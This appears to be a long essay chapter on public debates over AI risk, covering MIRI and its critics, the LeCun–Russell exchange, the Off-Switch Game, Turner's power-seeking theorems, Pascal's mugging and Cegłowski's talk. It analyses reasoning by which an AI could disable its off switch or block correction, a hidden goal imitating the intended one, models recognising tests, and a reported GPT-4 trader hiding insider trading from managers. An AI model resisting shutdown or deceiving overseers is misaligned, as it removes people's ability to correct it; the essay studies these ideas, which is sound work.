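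A 2017 page on Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky explained alignment concepts, suggests why the two sides misunderstood each other. It describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value, and adds that every formal proposal up to then had failed immediately. This confirms that MIRI regarded the function as an unsolved problem. But such a function would have to do much more than a chat model does when it gives an opinion on a situation described in a few sentences.

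Bensinger's 2013 essay fits Barnett's reading better than its slogan suggests. Its genie cares a great deal about the objective it received, but the programmers could not express what they meant. With a language model, they can at least say "be friendly" to a system that can interpret the words correctly. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it matched people in general science. When someone wrote in 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." He evidently expected the two abilities to arrive close together, which would have left nobody time to use AI that understood language to prepare for AI that could control Earth's destiny.

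Both sides have a case on the history. MIRI did not predict that advanced AI would misunderstand people, and it said repeatedly that understanding was not enough. But it also presented obtaining a usable description of human values as a difficult, unsolved task, often with stories in which that was the most visible thing to go wrong, so critics who came away with that problem in mind were not reading carelessly. In the 2023 discussion, Bensinger said that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system actually adopt the goal its developers train it towards.

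### How good the description has to be

Barnett's argument puzzled Soares, who settled on a different objection after some discussion. He said that the hard part of describing values had always been picking out something that would still be good after a superintelligence had pursued it as far as it could. Answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does, such as knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, would not provide that. Barnett thought this raised the standard after the fact, and asked Soares to name something in this area that people can do and models would still be unable to do by 2028.

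There is a reason for Soares's standard. Suppose that a model wrongly approves only one in a million harmful plans. Someone who asks it about ten plans will almost certainly see no mistakes. But a planner that searches a billion harmful plans for the one with the highest approval will find about a thousand that pass, and it may well choose one of them if they also score highest on its objective. MIRI described a related problem, edge instantiation, in which the best-scoring plan tends to be an extreme one, where a rule drawn from ordinary cases is least reliable. The accuracy a judge needs therefore depends on how hard another system searches for its errors, and good conversations with GPT-4 are little evidence that it would be accurate enough under such a search.

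But Barnett could answer that MIRI had not always asked for so much. In his 2022 essay on ruin, Yudkowsky wrote that he was talking only about an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone, not about perfect values. A planner can use a much cruder judge to reject any plan with a serious chance of mass death than to design the whole future. Soares also conceded that describing values was not all that hard if programmers could point the AI at human judgement instead of writing the values down, although pointing it correctly was still a problem. He said that choosing something worth pursuing had always been less than a fifth of the difficulty, and that most of the rest was getting an AI to pursue any particular goal.

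One reader, looking back on the argument, thought that the whole LessWrong community, including MIRI, had changed its mind. He wrote that in 2007 they had believed nobody could safely get even approximate human values into a convenient form, because only a superintelligence could do it and it would kill them first.

### Whether models act on the values they can describe

The remaining question is whether training makes a model adopt the values it can describe. Bensinger gave a reason to doubt that it does. He argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because whatever makes it reason badly about chemistry will probably hurt it in economics too, but an AI that doesn't care about human welfare can predict the stars just as accurately as one that does. He imagined developers who train an AI to want as many diamonds as possible and get one that wants to calculate digits of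 pi. If it works out that producing diamonds is the way to satisfy its developers, it will behave exactly like the AI they wanted, so training will have nothing to correct.

Another participant replied that training corrects whatever developers set it up to correct. If half the examples reward good conduct, a system is penalized for behaving badly just as surely as for getting its facts wrong. This is true of anything the developers can see and score, but it doesn't help with Bensinger's AI, whose scores are perfect. Bensinger still has to explain why training would produce a hidden goal plus a reason to imitate the right one, when it could produce the right one directly. His example shows that this could happen, but not how often it would.

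The way companies train chat models also weakens the separation between *H* and *A*. One common method resembles Hibbard's two-layer design. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the chat model's answers during training. The reward model often starts as a copy of a language model, so what that language model learned about people helps determine which answers score well. Here a good *A* makes it easier to build a good *H*, which is roughly what Loosemore and Barnett hoped for. The method still rewards whatever raters approve of, including mistakes they fail to notice.

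Several people in the 2023 discussion asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not have them. Nobody could read the network's goals directly, so both sides had to argue from its behaviour.

As of 2026, models also work as agents, so researchers have more relevant behaviour to examine. A researcher can ask a model whether it is acceptable to deceive a customer, give it a job that deception would make easier, and compare its answer with what it does. If the model condemns the lie and then tells it, it has a good *A* but its training has failed to make it act accordingly. Honest behaviour is weaker evidence that the training worked, because the model may have recognised the test or may not have been capable enough to see how deception would help.

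Vojta Kovarik, who took MIRI's side in the 2023 discussion, was willing to say that existing models care about people's preferences. He thought the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care robustly, which means that they have no competing aims, apply the right values in new situations, and keep to those values when they search much harder for ways to succeed. He said he would change his mind if there were a language model that nobody could trick into dropping its safeguards, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

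## AI researchers argue in public: Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell in 2016, LeCun against Russell in 2019

Most of the critics covered so far argued with MIRI directly, on blogs and forums. Oren Etzioni and Yann LeCun were mainstream AI researchers who each led a large laboratory, and they told the general public that fear of superintelligence was misplaced. Their main opponent each time was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Russell accepts much of the case for friendly AI but has never been on MIRI's staff.

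### A poll about dates

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous poll to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. AAAI gives the title of fellow for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll's only question was when the fellows thought "we will achieve" superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

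Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the replies were reassuring.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so on Etzioni's reading he was among the unworried. Bostrom would have been too, since he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Bostrom had also asked leading researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied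 saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They joked that his headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That headline would have been wrong too, because a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable. FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed and where Dafoe was a research associate, reported that the pair's more detailed comparison found similar results in the two surveys.

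Etzioni replied in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He listed three points of agreement: both sides should avoid personal attacks, scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He did not defend his argument that superintelligence poses no threat because it is far off.

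The poll is reasonable evidence that few leading researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence soon, although most of the fellows did not reply. But it concerns only when superintelligence might arrive, and Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Etzioni had made a more relevant objection the year before, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), that the dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". If a very intelligent machine need not have goals of its own, instrumental convergence need not apply to it. This objection barely came up in the 2016 exchange, but LeCun made a version of it three years later.

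### The robot that has to fetch the coffee

In September 2019 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as violent primates. Orangutans are highly intelligent, yet they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so LeCun and Zador expected them to serve whatever goals people set. The psychologist Steven Pinker has raised a similar objection.

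Much of this agrees with the orthogonality thesis, which also says that intelligence doesn't imply any particular goal. But the article did not discuss instrumental convergence, the argument that a machine would protect itself even without an instinct to do so. Russell made this argument when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a post on LessWrong's sister site for alignment researchers, preserves the discussion.

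Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions affect which state it reaches next and some states bring rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button, and it needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so.

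Adding a cost shows how far this reasoning goes. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and that there is a 10% chance of a shutdown before the robot delivers it. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

If it disables the switch, it is sure to deliver the coffee but loses *c* in reward, so it gets 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch is therefore worthwhile when *c* is less than 0.1. In general, the most reward the robot will give up to prevent a shutdown is the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the reward it would lose if shut down. In Russell's example, the robot lost no reward by pressing the button, so any chance of a shutdown made pressing it worthwhile.

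Zador objected that killing people is a risky way to get coffee, because other people, or robots built to protect them, would retaliate. The calculation supports him. If an attack carries a 30% chance that somebody destroys the robot first, attacking has an expected value of only 0.7, which is worse than leaving the switch alone. But a less risky way of protecting the switch can still be better for the robot than leaving it alone. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its switch, and Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

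### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it a "moronic" objective with no safeguards. He compared safeguards to the brakes in cars, which are there because cars without them would kill people, and he gave five reasons for confidence.

LeCun first noted that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, which is true if it has only one cup to deliver. If it has to bring coffee on each of the next ten mornings, and a shutdown today would be permanent, it stands to lose 10 cups' worth of reward and will give up as much as 1 to disable the switch. Many useful jobs, such as running a factory, have no set end.

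LeCun also said that designers would include safeguards in the objective. Suppose they subtract 5 from the robot's score whenever it injures someone. The robot will then leave the person unharmed, since it would never give up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. But it can still lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, until designers think of this and add a penalty for locked doors. These safeguards work to the extent that designers foresee the ways around them that lose little score, and a more capable planner will find more of those ways.

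LeCun's third reason was meant to deal with this. Designers could add new terms to the objective when a machine misbehaved, much as laws and schooling correct people. But in Russell's model, changing the robot's goal could keep it from fetching the coffee, just as a shutdown could, so the robot has the same reason to prevent the change. LeCun's argument therefore requires a machine that accepts correction, and designers' intention to correct it doesn't ensure that it will.

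LeCun's last two reasons were that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine designed only to stop it would win every time, given similar computing resources. With these he disputed the premise that a serious failure may not be correctable, rather than instrumental convergence. For the second reason, he asserted a general rule that specialised machines beat general ones. Russell called his opponents' defensive measures terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, took Russell to mean that the guard machines might also have the wrong goals and would be armed.

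Russell's best evidence came from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do. This is a good answer to the claim about stupidity, but Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, as LeCun expected designers to do. Russell acknowledged that Facebook had been able to make the change.

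The participants did find a central point of disagreement. Near the end, LeCun said he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they differed over the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio also worried that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

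### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell thought the fault lay in giving a machine a fixed objective that it treats as certainly right. He had already helped develop an alternative in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In this game, a robot aims to do what is good for a particular person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once without consulting her, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

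Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −2, perhaps because a child is asleep in the robot's path. She can see which is true. The two main choices are then worth

acting at once: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

waiting: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Disabling the switch would now leave the robot 0.2 worse off, even if doing so carried no penalty. She still switches it off 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, but only when the coffee would do harm. Avoiding that harm is part of the robot's objective, so it does better with a working switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that waiting is strictly better than either alternative if the person always chooses what is best for her and the robot is uncertain whether its plan is good or bad.

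People also make mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the person decides wrongly, whichever decision is right. Waiting is then worth 0.9 − 1.1*e*, and it stops being the better choice once *e* exceeds about 18%. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that the coffee is welcome.

| Robot's confidence that the coffee is welcome | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which it bypasses her |
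|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 | about 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.999 | about 0.2% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Russell's original coffee robot belongs in the bottom row. The robot is certain that coffee is good, so it treats every shutdown as a mistake, and a 10% chance of one is far more than it will tolerate. A robot is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because a toddler can't tell whether the car is making a mistake.

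A robot that has watched people for years may become confident about what they want, and if it has learnt something false about them, it will disable the switch in exactly the case where they need it. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be little use. The game also assumes that the robot's only source of information is the person's decision. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

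*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme, later extended the result to any pattern of belief and human error. It found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics and called some of the original assumptions about belief and error typically unrealistic.

The game's largest assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the person. Designers who could reliably give a machine that goal would have solved much of the problem of instilling human values. The game resolves the problem in Russell's example by using a different kind of machine, which supports his view that the usual kind is the problem. It also gives LeCun some support, since it describes a safeguard that a machine would have reason to keep.

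### How many goals favour staying on

Zador had also asked how typical Russell's example was. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, later complained that nobody in the Facebook discussion had realised they should be debating the probability that seeking power is the best way to achieve whatever goal an AI has. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the first theorems about this probability in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

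For example, suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the garden. Its first move either switches it off or keeps it on, and if it stays on, it can then choose between the kitchen and the garden. Rewards of 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six different orders, and being off gets the 5 in only two of them. In the other four, the robot does best by staying on. The same is true for any three different numbers. With a thousand possible final states, being off would be best in only one in a thousand of the possible orders.

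The theorems generalise this count. If the long-run options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, the first action is at least as good as the second for at least half of the ways of rearranging any set of rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour not dying immediately, even though most look nothing like the game's real score. Turner's sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters in one toy example. It suggested that for Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately.

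Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it by averaging how well an agent could do from a given state. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out scores 1/2, the average of one such number. A state that lets the agent choose between two permanent outcomes scores 2/3, the average of the higher of two. But the optimal move does not always lead to more power. In one of their examples, a move that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, while a move that leads to 2/3 is optimal for the rest.

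This refutes the claim that worries about self-preservation must come from imagining that machines are like people. It doesn't show that real AI systems will seek power, and the paper cautions that it doesn't prove anything about superintelligent agents. The 2019 theorems apply to agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The theorems also give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards. The paper doesn't establish whether an agent that gains power in this sense takes any away from people.

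Turner has since become more critical of the first paper. He says it badly errs in treating reward as what a trained agent tries to get. In practice, developers use reward as a signal to adjust a network, which may end up pursuing something else or nothing so definite. If so, counting reward functions does not show how many goals training produces. LeCun had made a related point in 2019, when he said that AI systems were trained in advance to optimise an objective and then carried out their task without regard to it.

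The sequel dropped the requirement that agents be optimal. It mainly requires that somebody can redirect the agent towards many different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its goal, and Turner thinks this version has some chance of applying to real training. The proofs still hold and he still likes the theorems, but he regards the usual worries about machines that maximise a utility function as subtly misguided. On the podcast Doom Debates, he recalled that in late 2021 he put the chance of doom at around 80 to 85% if people built AI with general human-level abilities. He began to reconsider in early 2022, after meeting the researcher Quintin Pope, and changed his mind about how AI systems acquire goals. He now says that technical alignment has gone "super awesome".

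### Gallow's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow first points out what he sees as a mistake in informal versions of the argument. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, a machine could benefit from more resources and still have no good reason to pursue them. If its only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would delay the delivery.

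Gallow then grants the defenders a great deal by supposing that a superintelligence called Sia has desires chosen at random, and asks what she would probably do. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is compatible with Turner's result, because in the example above, the robot is more likely to prefer staying on only because doing so gives it a second choice.

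He does find three biases. Sia tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to favour acts that leave her more choices later. She also tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. If an act might lead to any of several outcomes, its expected value is an average of their values, and averages are seldom extreme. So the best of several options is more often an act whose result is certain.

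This last bias can work against seizing power, since a plan to overpower humanity could go wrong in many ways. Discussing a draft of the paper, Gallow said that plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous, which favours them, but less predictable, which counts against them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. He concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

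Gallow's distinction between what is useful and what is worth pursuing is an improvement, and the calculation with *c* shows why it matters what an agent gives up in the pursuit. The milk example does less damage to MIRI's case, because MIRI is mostly concerned with long and difficult tasks. His probabilities also depend on the unrealistic assumption that we can learn nothing about how much Sia likes one possible world from how much she likes another. An agent that wants paperclips will like a world with a thousand of them almost as much as a world with a thousand and one. Gallow recognises the more basic problem that training a machine for a task may make it more likely to want that task than a random alternative, but he sets it aside for the sake of argument.

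Other philosophers have questioned parts of the argument that Gallow accepts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals, which would remove one of the three biases Gallow describes. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal, and examines whether the existing accounts can support his conclusion.

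### Etzioni's forecast and LeCun's position in 2026

Etzioni had left his remaining disagreement with Dafoe and Russell for time to settle, and ten years have now passed. None of the fellows who answered his poll expected superintelligence within a decade, and they were right, since no machine met Bostrom's definition in March 2026. The next deadline in the poll is 2041. The result doesn't show whether Etzioni was right to dismiss the threat, or whether he would still dismiss it.

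LeCun has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions*, a 2026 interview in the journal Daedalus, he and Manyika discuss the limitations of current mainstream approaches and what further progress would require. This dispute is about how to build very capable AI, and LeCun could be right about it without being right about safeguards.

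One of LeCun's reassurances from 2019 is weaker now that companies have turned language models into agents. He had told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies to meet an objective in the real world. LeCun imagined a future autonomous machine whose objective people could inspect and partly retrain. Such a machine would be easier to correct than a network whose goals nobody can read, but it would be closer to Russell's coffee robot, because it would plan to achieve an explicit objective.

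## Dylan Matthews, Maciej Cegłowski and the critics who judge the movement as well as the argument

Etzioni and LeCun argued about what machines would do. Other critics have looked at the people who believe the case for friendly AI, asking how they reason and who gains when others agree with them.

In the summer of 2015, Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference on effective altruism at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Effective altruists use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Matthews knew them mostly as people who paid for mosquito nets and campaigned on behalf of caged hens, and was taken aback that most of them wanted to talk about AI.

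Dylan Matthews's article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) was partly about the people in the effective altruism movement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his complaint that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests" of its members. He thought people with computer science degrees had persuaded one another that computer science research would save the world.

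Matthews also objected to the movement's reasoning. When he asked about global poverty, people told him that even a minute chance of reducing the risk from AI mattered more, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. The number is Bostrom's estimate of how many hundred-year lives there could be if people learn to travel between stars and run human minds on computers. Matthews replied by imagining a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless someone gives him $10 for a spell. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives the wizard the tiniest chance of being right should pay him. Ball (2021) later reprinted the wizard passage in *My expected value is bigger than yours*.

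### Pascal's mugging

The wizard is a version of a puzzle from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), published eight years earlier. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger still.

A common rule in the theory of reasoning assigns a lower probability to a hypothesis the longer its shortest description is. But a few symbols can describe an enormous number, so the mugger can raise the stakes much faster than the rule lowers the probability of his story. An AI that followed the rule strictly and tried to save as many lives as possible would hand over the money. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't say which step was wrong, and he asked philosophers for help. In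 Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, which credits Yudkowsky with the name, Blaise Pascal gives up his wallet.

Whether the case for friendly AI is a Pascal's mugging depends on how likely its proponents say a disaster is. The expected number of deaths is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

| Chance of extinction | Lives counted | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
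| 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 billion people alive now | 0.000008 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁵² possible future people | 10³⁷ |
| 5% | 8 billion people alive now | 400 million |

A disaster with a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of happening would have to kill 10¹⁵ people, about 125,000 times the present population, to produce one expected death. So anyone who relies on a probability that small also has to rely on astronomical numbers of future people. At 5%, the present population is enough, so someone who accepts that figure but cares nothing about future generations still has good reason to want somebody working on the problem. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* warns that people wrongly apply the term to any high-stakes argument, whatever the probability.

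### What MIRI said it was claiming

MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) replied to Matthews that MIRI thought disaster was highly probable if nobody tried to prevent it, and would work on something else if it came to think the risk very unlikely. It also quoted a 2013 statement in which Yudkowsky disclaimed "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about human extinction.

Part of the confusion came from mixing up the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that one person prevents it. At the conference, Bostrom told the audience that their probability of making a difference was "low". When MIRI asked what he meant, he said he had been talking about any single member of the audience, whose position resembled that of a volunteer in a presidential campaign. One effective altruist has put the chance that such a volunteer swings the election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, yet hardly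 anyone considers volunteering a case of Pascal's mugging.

The same writer later worked through an example for AI, assuming a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and five researchers who can raise the chance of solving the problem by 0.3 percentage points if they spend their careers on safety. Together they would have a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or about 1 in 17,000 each. He agreed that these guesses might be far too optimistic. But a critic who thinks so has to say which guess is wrong and argue from the evidence, as in any ordinary dispute.

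MIRI's reply corrected what Matthews had said about MIRI, but it didn't show that he had invented the argument he attacked. People at the conference had made that argument to him, and Bostrom had published the arithmetic. The reply also gave defenders more to prove, because a claim of high probability requires all six premises to be fairly likely, while Pascal's mugging requires only that they be possible. Matthews had raised some doubts about the premises, such as whether intelligence alone would give a computer power over people, but by one critic's account he gave them a single paragraph.

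Matthews also argued that nobody can tell whether a $1,000 gift to MIRI cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the first would make it a brilliant donation and the second a worthless one. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that nobody should ever use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. In his example, a tornado carries off a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous machine, a meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie in the presidential election, and the researcher wins the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander put the probability of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the number Matthews had treated as a reasonable guess.

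This rules out the figure of 10⁻⁶⁶, but it also exposes the flaw in the argument Matthews heard. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, any chance above 10⁻⁵² of saving them is worth more than one expected life, so every sensible estimate favours the donation and no realistic evidence could change the answer. The calculation also assumes that the gift helps. Matthews worried that paying for more AI research might bring the disaster closer, and if a gift is as likely to raise the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ as to lower it by the same amount, the two effects cancel out however many lives are at stake. Some effective altruists now take this worry seriously, because early talk about AI risk may have encouraged people to found the companies that are now racing to develop AI.

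Alexander said that people worried about AI did not depend on Pascalian arguments or use them often. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, written by organisers, was more conciliatory and said that effective altruists needed to take Matthews's criticisms seriously.

### Cegłowski on cats, emus and his roommate

Evans called worry about superintelligence "the smart person's Kool Aid" in *The Great AI Swindle* (January 2015). Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made a similar point in a much better-known talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", given in Zagreb in October 2016. The text, *Superintelligence* (2016), is on his website, Idle Words. The talk is very funny, though some of its arguments have held up less well than its jokes. In one joke, a robot that tells jokes spends a weekend improving itself until everyone who hears it dies laughing.

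Cegłowski distinguished between judging arguments on their merits, which he called the inside view, and looking at the people who make them, which he called the outside view. Most of his arguments from the inside view deny a particular premise.

Cegłowski doubted that intelligence is something a machine could maximise, since human-level intelligence might be a trade-off against something else. He also doubted that intelligence brings power. His examples were that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that the Australian army failed to defeat emus with machine guns in the 1930s. These examples are weaker than they look, because a cat doesn't understand speech and has no use for money. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) points out that a machine without a body could act through people if it was good enough at persuading and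 deceiving them.

Cegłowski argued that complex minds probably have complex motivations, so a paperclip maximiser might spend its time writing poems about paperclips. He also gave the example of his roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. The orthogonality thesis allows for such minds, and complex motivations needn't include any concern for people. A company that trained an AI as idle as the roommate would retrain it until it did some work, so the AIs in use are unlikely to be idle.

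Cegłowski's predictions about learning have a mixed record. He said that progress was coming from pouring huge amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks whose workings nobody could read, which describes the following decade well. He also expected an AI to need a long childhood among people, perhaps lasting decades, but language models learnt from text that people had already written, and their training takes months. His point that even Intel's best chip designers could not make a chip on a desert island has held up better. It repeats Hanson's argument that ability lies in a whole economy.

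One of Cegłowski's objections supports MIRI's view that AI is dangerous. He asked how people who can't even build a secure webcam would write flawless ethics for a self-improving machine when they get only one try. Karnofsky had used the same point against MIRI's plan, but it is a poor reason to think that there is no danger.

The talk begins with the physicists at Los Alamos, who worried in 1945 that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Their calculations showed a satisfactory margin of safety, and they went ahead. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the physicists had checked the idea instead of making fun of it. Cegłowski attributed their confidence to a fairly good understanding of nuclear reactions, but later in the talk he compared the present understanding of minds to alchemy. If that comparison is right, nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, and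 Cegłowski has no better grounds for claiming a margin of safety than MIRI has for forecasting disaster.

The same commenter asked whether Cegłowski would have given the same talk if Bostrom had been in the audience with an hour to prepare a reply. That is a fair test, and the roommate argument fails it, because Bostrom would have asked why the argument for instrumental convergence was wrong. But the commenter then wrongly attributed to Cegłowski the claim that anything resembling science fiction is physically impossible.

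### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski imagines people in robes coming to the door and saying that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems unanswerable. He advises noticing the robes, the beads and the remote compound, and not joining. He borrowed part of this reasoning from Alexander, who as a young man believed each crackpot history he read until he read the next one. The histories contradicted one another, so finding one convincing was evidently weak evidence that it was true.

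Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 startling claims about the future are true, and that clever advocates can make 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones sound convincing. That gives 90 convincing truths and 9,990 convincing falsehoods, so a convincing claim has about a 0.9% chance of being true. Cegłowski is right that a brilliant argument, taken alone, should move people only a little. But suppose the convincing claims are also tested by their predictions, and 90% of the true ones pass but only 1% of the false ones. Then 81 truths and about 100 falsehoods remain, and the chance rises to 45%. It is sensible to start by distrusting clever people, but evidence that doesn't depend on their cleverness should change that.

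The conclusion also depends on the starting probability, which varies with the comparison chosen. Engineers who warn about their own machines have a better record than UFO cults' dreadful one, and Cegłowski's comparison groups AI warnings with the cults' before any argument is considered. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute over comparisons "reference class tennis".

One LessWrong reader defended the talk as a case for very strong initial doubt, which would take a great deal of evidence to overcome. The commenter who had brought up Los Alamos replied that there was plenty of evidence and that important people now took alignment seriously. The appeal to important people is an outside argument, the same kind that defenders of the friendly AI case dislike when Cegłowski uses it.

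Much of Cegłowski's outside case concerns what the belief does to people. He thought it made them grandiose, drew their attention from poverty and surveillance, and encouraged rich men to think they were Batman. All of that could be true even if the believers were right about AI. His comparison with string theory concerns evidence instead. He called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", which was nearly true of superintelligence in 2016. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk and repeated the comparison in June 2026, but by then researchers had been experimenting on capable models for years. Häggström mentions one study in which GPT-4, acting as a trader in a simulation, used inside information and hid this from its managers. He calls such cases isolated and relatively harmless, but they are experiments that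 bear on premises Cegłowski thought nobody could test.

### AI ethics against AI safety

Cegłowski ended by saying that the pressing questions about machine learning were how people would use it to exploit one another and who would hold power. This is now the main complaint of many researchers in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions, disinformation, loss of privacy and data centres' energy use. In this dispute, AI safety means work on the risk that AI escapes human control. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought until 2022 that the two terms meant much the same, compared the fields to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python.

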